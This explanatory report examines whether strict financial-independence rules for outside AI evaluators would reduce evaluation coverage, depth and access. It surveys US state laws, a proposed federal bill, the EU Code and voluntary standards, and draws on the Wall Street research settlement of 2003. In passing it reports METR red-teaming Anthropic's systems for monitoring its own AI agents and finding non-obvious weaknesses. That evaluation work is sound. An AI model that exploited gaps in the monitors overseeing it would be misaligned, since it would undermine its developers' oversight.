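# Does enforced evaluator independence reduce coverage and access in AI auditing?

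## Financial independence, coverage and access: the definitions and the argument

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, increasingly let outside evaluators test those models and examine how they manage the risks. Laws and voluntary agreements now call for such checks, and many supporters want the evaluators to be financially independent of the developers, because a financial tie could reward favourable findings. But developers' money may also help keep evaluators in business, and a business relationship may be part of why developers give them access. A strict independence rule could therefore make findings more trustworthy but leave fewer evaluators, who do less thorough work and have less access.

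Suppose a developer is about to release a model and needs an outsider to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Three organisations apply. The first has worked for the developer for two years and earns much of its income from it. The second employs a senior scientist who owns shares in the developer. The third has no ties to the developer but has never tested a model this capable. A rule against financial ties may exclude one or both of the experienced applicants, depending on its wording. Whether the public benefits depends on how much the excluded applicants would have softened their findings in the developer's favour, and on how well the newcomer can test the model.

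### What an evaluator does, and how money might bias it

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of third-party evaluators into evaluation and verification. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it, such as the model's ability to plan a cyberattack. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as the amount of computing power a developer reports having used in training. An audit, which may involve both, systematically examines a company's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the company's information is accurate or that it meets a standard.

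Developers' own staff also do much of this work. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), granted that a company's assessment of itself benefits from access to the relevant material, but warned that companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, expects outsiders to confirm safety claims and to contribute their own methods and expertise. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers freedom from conflicts of interest important even when choosing which risks to test.

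Financial dependence can bias an evaluation even when nobody lies. An evaluator has to decide how many attempts to allow before concluding that a model cannot do a task, whether a borderline score deserves a warning, and what goes at the top of the report. If it hopes to be hired again, it has a reason to make these decisions in the client's favour, and it may do so without noticing. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" wherever auditors compete for contracts that the audited companies award. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises a similar objection to bills under which governments would license private bodies to certify developers, but the developers would typically select and pay those bodies.

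### Five degrees of financial independence

Rules against financial ties differ considerably in what they forbid. Five rules, ordered from weakest to strictest, cover most proposals. Each includes the bans in the weaker rules.

1. The evaluator takes no fee that depends on the result.
2. The evaluator holds no equity in the client.
3. The evaluator does no other business with the client, such as consulting.
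4. The client does not choose the evaluator. A regulator or some other body assigns one, though the client may still pay.
5. The evaluator takes no money from the client at all.

Larkfield is an invented evaluator, a nonprofit of twenty-five people. A developer picked it from several bidders and pays it a flat fee to test a new model. Larkfield's lead scientist on the job used to work for the developer and kept her shares in it. Larkfield also sells the developer a software tool for monitoring AI agents.

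The ban on contingent fees does not affect Larkfield, because its fee is flat. The equity ban excludes the firm, or perhaps only the scientist. Many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the audited company and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Larkfield could meet that rule by moving the scientist to a supporting role. The ban on other business would still exclude Larkfield until it gave up the monitoring tool and the income from it.

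Larkfield can meet the first three rules on its own, at some cost, but no evaluator can meet the two strictest, the fourth and fifth, alone. Even if Larkfield sold the shares and dropped the tool, it would fail the fourth because the developer chose Larkfield for the job. If a regulator assigned Larkfield instead, it would pass the fourth but fail the fifth, because the developer would still be paying it. Both rules need a new institution to assign evaluators, and the fifth also needs one to pay them.

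Evaluators and developers have mostly endorsed the weaker independence rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a network of evaluation organisations, rules out contingent payment and other significant commercial business, and would bar developers from owning or governing an evaluator. It calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but does not require that someone other than the developer choose or pay the evaluator. Anthropic, a developer, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

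Whether a fee makes an evaluator dependent on a client is partly a question of its size. Other fields often set the threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees from one client. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same amount would need ten clients to stay at 10%, and seven to stay under 15%. There are few frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold.

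The fifth degree also has unclear boundaries. A pooled fund collects money from companies and pays evaluators through a separate body, so the developer's money still reaches Larkfield indirectly. The sensible reading is that such a fund complies if the developer cannot direct or withhold the payment. Free use of a developer's models is harder to classify. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator controls, at least for the funded period, but treat credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. A ban on cash that ignored credits would still let an evaluator depend on the developer for them.

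### Coverage, depth and access

Coverage is the number of companies, models and risks that evaluators examine, and the number of evaluators who examine them. One way to measure it is to count evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and classifies 68% of them as internal. Such a count can hide gaps in the risks examined. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that assessments using non-public information concentrated on a few risks, mainly biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats and deception by models. They knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

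Depth is how thorough a single evaluation is, which depends on its staff, time, methods and expertise. A count of evaluations doesn't measure depth, because an afternoon with a standard benchmark and a three-month investigation each add one to the count.

Access is what an evaluator may see, use, ask and publish. The public interface that any customer can use is at the low end. For work inside a company, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to infrastructure, personnel and documents. Access allows a deeper evaluation but does not guarantee one. Apollo Research (*Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) warns that even employee-like access "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence.

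Financial independence, coverage and access can move in opposite directions. In March 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR had one person spend three weeks inside Anthropic, attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found weaknesses, some of them "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This was deep work with unusual access, but it covered only part of one safeguard at one company. Three weeks of quick tests through public interfaces might have covered every major developer's latest model, but would probably have missed those weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues describe the same trade-off across the field, where evaluators could not immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the most rigorous audit, but could probably offer lighter audits widely.

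A rule that drives out some evaluators therefore need not harm all three. Coverage of risks may hardly change if the evaluators who leave were duplicating other evaluators' tests. But if the only team with the right specialist leaves, one risk may no longer be tested in any depth, even though the number of evaluators has barely changed.

### Independence that money rules do not reach

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still lack editorial independence, which is control over its methods, conclusions and published text. Larkfield might be funded entirely by foundation grants but, in return for access, give the developer a broad redaction right, the power to remove information from the public report. Or it might take the developer's fee under a contract that gives Larkfield full control over the text.

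Organisational independence concerns who owns and governs the evaluator, and who supplies what it needs to operate. Adan and colleagues point out that an evaluator may publish independently while relying on precarious infrastructure, so it can remain independent only while others are willing to support it.

Social independence is the hardest kind to write into a rule. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes that disclosure and argues that the standards that bind accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects to the movement of staff between industry and evaluators, and to the charitable funding of many of the forum's members.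 In a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he describes a hypothetical evaluator whose founder gave his shares in a developer to his sister, takes money from a charity belonging to the developer's investor, and receives a job offer from the sister during the evaluation. He argues that AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, has gaps that would allow such ties.

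Some disputes about independence have little to do with developers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. A strict rule on developer funding could push evaluators towards these other ties. If Larkfield loses the developer's fee, it may turn to a donor who became rich from AI shares.

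### The argument from Wall Street

The case against strict financial independence borrows from the history of stock research. Sell-side analysts work at banks and brokers and publish research on companies for investors. In 2003 US regulators reached a settlement with large banks that separated this research from investment banking, the business of helping companies to raise money and buy one another. The argument runs:

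1. The separation cut analyst coverage after 2003.
2. It did so by removing a cross-subsidy: income from investment banking had been paying for research.
3. AI evaluation depends on a similar subsidy from developers.
4. Developers give access in return for a commercial relationship.
5. No other funding or legal right would fill the gap.

Therefore strict financial independence would cut the coverage, depth and access of AI evaluation.

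These losses would have different causes. Coverage would fall if evaluators depend on developers' money and nobody replaces it. Access would fall if developers open their systems only to business partners and no law requires them to admit others. Depth could suffer in either case, since thorough work needs both staff time and access to the system. The Wall Street history is a precedent, and the claims about AI could be true even if that history is wrong. The argument also omits the loss of expert staff. A ban on equity takes away no subsidy, but it can still exclude experts whom an evaluator cannot replace.

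Comparing analyst numbers before and after 2003 would not be enough to establish premise 1, because technology stocks had collapsed shortly before and banks might have cut research anyway. It would count against the premise if the decline began well before the settlement or was equally steep at firms the settlement did not cover.

Even if the settlement did reduce coverage, the lost subsidy may not be the reason. Compliance costs could have reduced it, or banks may have lost interest in research they had published mainly to win banking clients. Premise 2 would look doubtful if banks replaced the lost income from other sources and still stopped covering companies.

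Much of premise 3 depends on the word "similar". Larkfield's testing is cross-subsidized if it tests models at a loss and covers the loss with profits from its monitoring tool, but not if a developer pays it a flat fee for the test. The 2003 separation therefore comes closest to the third degree of independence, the ban on other business, and is a weaker guide to what would happen if developers could not pay for evaluations at all. On either reading of "similar", the premise would fail if evaluators' accounts showed that developers supply little of their income, or if evaluators who refuse developers' money do as much work as those who take it. The mapping in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* is the right kind of data for checking this, though a full test would also need the amounts of money involved.

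Evidence that developers give unpaid evaluators the same access as paid ones would count strongly against premise 4. Brundage and colleagues trace the pressure on evaluators to their need for cooperative relationships with developers, and unpaid evaluators can have such relationships too. If access depends on goodwill, a ban on payment would leave access roughly unchanged and evaluators with much the same reason to please developers.

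Proposals alone cannot refute premise 5, though there are many. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a funding scheme, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Stronger evidence against it would be a fund that already pays evaluators about as much as developers do, or an enforced law that makes developers admit evaluators they did not choose. Either alone would answer only half of the premise. For example, with a grant but no right of entry, Larkfield could keep testing whatever the public can use but could not insist on seeing anything else.

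## What AI laws and standards now require of evaluators

From January 2028, Illinois will give auditors a legal right to see internal material at the largest AI developers. Like California, it will still let developers choose and pay their evaluators. Most of the rules written so far follow this pattern, though legislators have banned fees that depend on the result and, in some cases, ownership ties. On the scale of five degrees, these rules are at the first or second, though some vague wording might reach the third.

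### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Each must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the thresholds, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risks and assesses its internal controls, but the Act does not require the auditor to test a model.

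The Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either "has a financial interest" in the other, so neither can own part of the other. The developer may pay the auditor "for its services", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. These rules impose the first degree of independence, which bans contingent fees, and at least part of the second.

Beyond that, the rule is unclear because the Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". Larkfield, the hypothetical evaluator, sells the developer a monitoring tool, and its lead scientist owns shares in the developer. A strict reader would call the tool contract a financial interest, since Larkfield loses money if the developer cancels it. A lenient reader would say that the phrase usually means ownership or investment, and that the Act lets a developer pay for the auditor's "services" without limiting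 these to the audit. The scientist's shares are also hard to classify, because the ban applies to "the third party", which may mean only the firm. For individual staff, the Act requires the audit report to include any conflicts of interest. On the lenient reading, Larkfield could keep both the tool contract and the scientist, as long as it disclosed her shares.

The auditor's right of access is firmer. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. But "materials" suggests documents, and Charnock and colleagues treat access to infrastructure and access to personnel as two separate kinds. An auditor who wanted to interview engineers, or to attack a monitoring system as METR did at Anthropic,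 might still need the developer's consent.

The developer also controls the public version of the report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". It may make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each kind of redaction, as far as those concerns permit.

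Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce these duties in court. Penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. Illinois has broadly adopted the Sarbanes-Oxley model for auditors of listed companies, in which the client pays the auditor but the law guarantees access.

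### California and Connecticut

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on auditors on 9 September 2026. The first gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Such an organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but the payment terms can't depend on the results. The agency must also consider whether the organisation has any "operational or management dependence" on the company.

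That phrase does not mention financial dependence. The agency considers only whether the organisation manages its conflicts so that "financial relationships do not impact the judgment and decisionmaking" of its staff and leadership. SB 813 therefore imposes only the first degree. Larkfield might qualify while keeping its shares and its monitoring tool, if the agency accepted its conflict policy. The reference to market rates is presumably meant to stop a developer from overpaying a friendly verifier, but the market rate may be hard to determine when there are few sellers and the work is custom-made.

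AB 1405, the companion bill, creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor must decline a job if it has a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that one would reasonably expect to impair its independence. "Reasonable compensation" for the audit does not count as such an interest by itself. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, so Larkfield could not audit safeguards that include its own monitoring tool. It also could not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

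This comes close to the third degree, but it uses a standard of reasonableness instead of a list of banned contracts, so it might allow a small consulting job but not a large one. CalMatters' text exempts licensed accountants from these independence rules if they follow those of their own profession.

Neither California bill requires developers to hire an auditor or gives auditors a right of access. The earlier frontier AI laws in California and New York don't require developers to hire one either, and only make large developers describe how they use third parties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". Under AB 1405, an auditor must record any material gaps in the evidence or access it had, but it only has to give that report to the client. Miranda Bogen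 of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that she saw the bills as a first step towards a system with more required audits. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but said it would prefer federal requirements.

Connecticut is trying a smaller version, a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, calls the scheme voluntary. The pilot starts in July 2027, according to BABL AI, which sells AI audits. State approval limits who can do the work, but the pilot reaches the fourth degree of independence only if the state also assigns a verifier to each company. The rules may change before the pilot begins. *Public Act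 No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) created a working group to evaluate the laws under which such verifiers operate, and its report is due by 1 February 2027.

### The federal bill and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further on independence than any of the state laws. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), members of both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026 and it went to committee. It will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

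The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two separate checks. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they comply with their own safety frameworks, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other, as in Illinois. For developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, licensed verifiers would also assess whether the company's precautions against catastrophic risk were good enough. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, an unofficial summary, these assessments would take place at least every six months, and verifiers would have timely access to unredacted materials.

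To get a licence, a verifier would have to demonstrate "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", which differs from independence from a single client. An evaluator with ten frontier developers as equal clients would get only 10% of its fees from each, but all of its fees from the industry. Read literally, the phrase could exclude such an evaluator even if it took no money from the company it was assessing, so the requirement could go beyond the fifth degree. But elsewhere the U.S. House text refers to "adequate independence", secured through reports on the verifier's funding and checks on its staff and leaders. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the regulations, and much would depend on what it considered adequate.

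The licence would also give a verifier a reason to be strict. The department would have to revoke it if models the verifier had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. A lenient verifier could lose its whole business, and that risk might outweigh the wish to please one client. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, sees the use of competing private specialists as one of the bill's strengths.

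While Congress considers the bill, the White House has relied on promises. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the administration that contained four commitments but set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed on deadlines in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance.

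The list calls for an "independent" board committee but only an "external" auditor. A company could therefore hire a firm that it partly owned or that already sold it other services, and could decide what the auditor saw. Stan adds that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. Because the pledges are voluntary, a company that misses the deadline faces political embarrassment but no set penalty. A regulator might try to treat the broken promise as deceiving customers under general consumer law. The promise is also easy to keep, because signing a contract on 30 December would be enough.

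### The European Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree that models posing systemic risks will be tested by qualified independent external evaluators as well as by their own staff. An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. California's SB 813 uses nearly the same wording but omits "financial".

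The Code does not ban fees, and it does not say what share of an evaluator's income can come from a developer before the evaluator counts as dependent. Presumably an evaluator that earned 5% of its income from a developer would pass and one that earned half would fail. The rule is hard to place among the five degrees because it may permit a consulting contract that the third degree forbids, but exclude an evaluator whose only business with the developer is one very large testing contract.

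The developer selects the evaluator and agrees to provide adequate access, information and time. It can do without an external evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already gone through the full assessment. It can also do without one if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint a qualified independent evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

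### Voluntary standards

Evaluators have asked for more than most of these laws provide, especially on access. In its letter of 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum called for embedded evaluators to have the same level of access as a developer's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff and direct communication with the board. The Forum also called for developers to embed several organisations across the main risk areas and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company. It said that any redactions should be time-limited and should protect only a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

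The letter's financial restrictions go only as far as about the third degree, and even there its ban on other "significant" business would allow a minor contract. More than 100 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The heads of evaluation organisations such as Transluce and FAR.AI also signed, and they could win work if developers followed the letter's advice.

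AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets out conditions of this kind as defined terms that an evaluator can adopt, though no regulator enforces it. The forum cites early adoption by Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, but acknowledges that far more work is needed.

Brundage and colleagues propose banning lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit. Illinois law does not settle whether individual auditors may own such shares. The proposed ban would presumably still allow a lead auditor to own an index fund that contains the company's stock. It is stricter than Illinois law, if that law is read leniently, but more lenient than a ban on shareholding by the whole team.

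Brundage and colleagues also want to standardise how thorough audits are. They define AI Assurance Levels, which set out what an audit at each level can and cannot conclude, and recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Illinois refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which gives auditors much more freedom to decide how thorough to be.

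The main terms compare as follows.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who chooses | Forbidden ties | Guaranteed access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Financial interest of either side in the other; pay based on results | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| California SB 813 | Developer may pay market rates | Developer, if it wants a verifier | Pay based on results; operational or management dependence | None |
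| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Developer may pay | Developer, if it wants an audit | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; some recent employment | None, but the auditor must report gaps to the client |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Developer may pay the compliance auditor | Developer, but verifiers need a licence | Financial interest of either side in the other; verifiers must be independent of the AI industry | Unredacted materials for licensed verifiers |
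| EU Code, voluntary | Developer may pay, short of financial dependence | Developer | Financial, operational or management dependence | Adequate access, information and time, with exceptions |
| White House accord, voluntary | Developer | Developer | None listed | None listed |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Left open, but funding must survive unflattering findings | Left open | Ownership or governance by a developer; other significant business; pay based on results | None, but recommends that of highly privileged employees |

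### Too weak, or too early?

AI Frontiers' complaint that developers hire their own referees applies to nearly every row of the table. Suppose Larkfield audits a developer under the Illinois Act in 2028 and finds serious deviations from its safety framework. The developer must pay the agreed fee, but it can hire someone else in 2029. The Act sets no minimum term for auditors and does not require a developer to explain why it replaced one. Bans on equity and contingent fees don't remove an auditor's incentive to be lenient so that it is hired again.

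Some parts of the Act counter the auditor's incentive to please the developer. The lead auditor must sign the report, the report must describe material deviations, and state officials receive a copy. An auditor who approved a company shortly before a disaster would have trouble finding other work. But this risk is a weaker deterrent if outsiders cannot tell a careful audit from a careless one, and the developer's redactions may make it harder to tell. Paying auditors from a pooled fund or having a regulator assign them would address the incentive directly, but none of these laws provides for either.

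The prospect of a job with the client is another incentive that the rules barely address. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of completing an audit. The enacted version, according to CalMatters, bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are participating in the audit.

Other critics think that legislators have demanded a service that hardly anyone can supply. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois has described "a profession that does not exist". Accounting firms know how to check a company against a written framework but have not yet combined this with expertise in frontier models. Specialist evaluators have the expertise, but they test models and do not usually certify compliance. The Act provides no licence, register or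 disciplinary board. Malackowski and Malackowski expect a profession to develop in response to the mandate, as they say happened in accounting after the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, and they do not regard the current gap as a reason to repeal the Act.

Malackowski and Malackowski co-founded AIQA Global, a company that sells AI assurance, so they have an interest in the claim that existing evaluators are unsuitable. In support of it, they write that many evaluators have research relationships with developers and that the Act forbids such relationships. This argument is doubtful because the Act forbids a financial interest, and an unpaid research collaboration is not obviously one.

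Other sources also point to a shortage. Brundage and colleagues, who support auditing, list rapid growth in auditor capacity among the conditions for making it work. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce, which speaks for businesses that might have to buy audits, opposed a draft of AB 1405 as "premature" because the field lacked objective standards. The final text partly allows for this gap by requiring auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The White House deadline will give an early indication of supply, because six large companies need an auditor by then, a year before the Illinois mandate begins.

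Under the EU Code, a developer that searches properly and finds no qualified independent evaluator may go ahead without one, so a strict view of independence could reduce coverage without anyone breaking a rule. The Illinois Act has no such exception, and a developer that fails to get an audit is liable for a penalty. Developers there have good reason to argue for the lenient reading of "financial interest". State officials may be tempted to accept it in the first years, since the strict reading could leave few auditors or none.

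## Analyst coverage after research was separated from investment banking in 2003

The fear that strict independence rules would leave too few auditors draws on what happened on Wall Street after 2003. The largest US investment banks agreed to keep bankers away from stock research, and around that time they cut analysts and stopped covering companies faster than other brokers did. But the total number of US analysts stayed fairly level, and the banks made their cuts just after the collapse of a stock market boom that had paid for much of the hiring.

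### How banks paid for research

Banks mostly gave their stock research away. Merkley, Michaely and Pacelli (2013) note in *Does the scope of the sell-side analyst industry matter?* that analysts at most firms generated no revenue directly but did so indirectly. Investors who liked the research sent their trades through the bank, which charged commission. A well-regarded analyst also helped the bank win investment banking work, such as managing a company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

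*The effects of regulation on industry structure and trade generation* (Choi, Clarke and colleagues, 2008) cites average revenue per brokerage firm of $154 million from trading and $97 million from investment banking for 1994 to 2003. Banking therefore supplied just under two fifths of this combined revenue. The figures cover whole firms, so they do not show how much of the research budget each business paid for.

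Trading income gave analysts a reason to be optimistic even if they had no connection to investment bankers. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work by Irvine, who found that buy recommendations brought a broker more trades than sell recommendations did. This is probably because any investor can buy a share, but most will sell only if they already own it.

### What regulators found and changed

New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began investigating the bank Merrill Lynch in June 2001. Internal emails showed analysts disparaging stocks they recommended in public (Dong, 2011, *Did Small Investors Benefit from the Global Settlement?*). Federal and state regulators and the industry's self-regulatory bodies then jointly investigated other large banks. The investigators alleged that bankers had evaluated analysts and influenced their pay, helped decide which companies analysts covered, and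 implicitly promised favourable research to potential clients, according to *Securities Research* (2012), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

On 28 April 2003 the regulators announced the Global Research Analyst Settlement with ten firms, among them Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup's investment bank. The firms neither admitted nor denied the allegations and agreed to pay about $1.4 billion. Two more banks settled on much the same terms in 2004. The main changes, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), the federal securities regulator's announcement, were these:

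- Analysts' pay could no longer depend, directly or indirectly, on investment banking revenue or on what bankers thought of them.
- Senior managers had to set the research budget without input from bankers and without regard to specific banking revenues.
- Bankers lost any say over which companies analysts covered, and analysts could no longer help pitch for banking business.
- The two departments had to sit apart, behind firewalls that restricted contact between them.
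- For five years, each bank had to offer its customers research from at least three independent firms. An independent consultant had the final say over what to buy.

A milder set of rules already applied to nearly every broker. In July 2002 two self-regulatory bodies, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), stopped bankers from supervising analysts and banned tying analysts' pay to specific banking deals. In 2003 they also banned analysts from joining pitches. They did not require brokers to separate the departments physically or to keep bankers out of the research budget.

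A settling bank could still spend its general profits on research, and an academic told GAO that an analyst's pay could depend on the whole firm's profits, including those from banking. But the bank had lost its commercial reason to spend the money on covering any particular company, because the coverage could no longer help win that company's banking business.

### Why small companies lose coverage first

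A simple model shows how this change could reduce coverage. Let *a* be the yearly trading income that a bank earns by covering a stock, *b* the banking income that the coverage helps it win, and *c* the cost of the coverage. The bank covers the stock if *a* + *b* ≥ *c*. If a rule removes *b*, the bank covers the stock only if *a* ≥ *c*, so it drops every stock for which *a* < *c* ≤ *a* + *b*.

The five companies below are invented. Each costs $200,000 a year to cover, and the amounts are in thousands of dollars.

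| Company | Trading income *a* | Banking income *b* | *a* + *b* | Covered before the rule | Covered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large oil producer | 900 | 600 | 1,500 | Yes | Yes |
| Mid-sized retailer | 260 | 50 | 310 | Yes | Yes |
| Small software company | 80 | 300 | 380 | Yes | No |
| Small drug developer | 50 | 170 | 220 | Yes | No |
| Small manufacturer | 40 | 20 | 60 | No | No |

Coverage falls from four companies to two. The oil producer had brought in the most banking income, but it keeps its analyst because trading income alone pays for one. The software company and the drug developer lose theirs. An analyst needs almost as much time to understand a small company as a large one, but investors trade far fewer of the small company's shares. A small company that is growing may need to raise money often, and the banking fees from that could have covered the rest of the analyst's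 cost. The manufacturer had no analyst before the separation because it brings in too little income of either kind to pay for one.

Coverage was already very uneven when the settlement began. In September 2003 the 100 largest stocks averaged 23 analysts each, according to *Losing coverage* (2003) in IR Impact, a trade publication for investor relations staff. The average for all public companies was two, and most had none. Losing a few analysts would therefore matter less to a large company than to a small one, which might lose its only analyst.

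Replacing the subsidy could cost less than the subsidy did. The bank has lost $470,000 of banking income on the two companies it dropped, but it would cover them again for $270,000 ($120,000 for the software company and $150,000 for the drug developer). Whoever paid would have to know which companies had fallen short and by how much. Splitting the money equally among all five companies, at $54,000 each, would not restore coverage of either dropped company.

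The model treats each stock separately, although analysts usually follow a whole industry. A bank that dismisses its only software analyst stops covering every software company at once, including any that were profitable to cover. But a smaller broker with lower costs might pick up some of the companies it dropped.

### What happened to the number of analysts

Coverage had begun to fall well before the settlement. In June 2003, two months after the settlement, IR Impact's *Wall Street under reconstruction* (2003) cited a Los Angeles Times figure that the number of public companies with Wall Street coverage had dropped by 25% since 1999. Part of the drop must be due to companies that had failed or merged.

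Merkley and colleagues counted analysts from 1989 to 2011 in I/B/E/S, a database of earnings forecasts. The total rose from about 2,000 at the start of the 1990s to a peak of 3,226 at the end of 1999, then ranged between about 2,700 and 3,200 in the 2000s. The share of listed companies with at least one analyst rose gradually over the two decades. Large brokers shrank in the later years while small ones grew. These counts show no market-wide collapse in coverage after 2003.

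To isolate the effect of the rules, Merkley and colleagues compared brokers with at least ten analysts over the three years before and the three years after September 2001. They argue that the market expected new regulation by then. After that date, each of the twelve settling banks lost about one more analyst a month than other brokers did. Over three years, that is about 430 analysts across the twelve banks, or one in seven of the roughly 3,000 in the country.

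The study also found that the affected brokers dropped five to eight more companies a month than the others, which adds up to 180 to 288 more per broker over three years. Since several brokers often covered the same company, these figures do not show how many companies were left with no analyst.

The study could also measure a loss at a bank that had not shrunk, because its method compares changes in the pace of hiring. Suppose a bank added one more analyst a month than its rivals before September 2001 and only kept pace with them afterwards. The estimate would be the same as for a bank that kept pace before and then lost one more analyst a month than its rivals. Large banks hired quickly in the late 1990s, so some of the measured loss may be the end of unusual growth.

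### Was the settlement the cause?

Three other changes at about the same time could each have reduced coverage. From October 2000 the SEC's Regulation FD stopped companies from giving important news to favoured analysts before everyone else, which made some research less valuable to trading clients. In 2001 US exchanges finished switching from fractions to decimal prices, which narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices that many brokers earned money from. In the model, both changes reduce *a*. The end of the technology boom reduced *b* without any rule, because few companies were selling shares. If the software company and the drug developer had stopped raising money, they would have lost their analysts anyway.

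The causes can also combine. If the retailer's trading income falls by a quarter, from 260 to 195, the bank still covers the retailer because the 50 of banking income brings the total to 245, above the cost of 200. If the rule removes the banking income but trading income stays at 260, the bank also keeps its coverage. If both happen, the remaining income of 195 is less than the cost, and the retailer loses its analyst. Neither change alone would have caused the loss, so a study could not correctly attribute it to just one of them.

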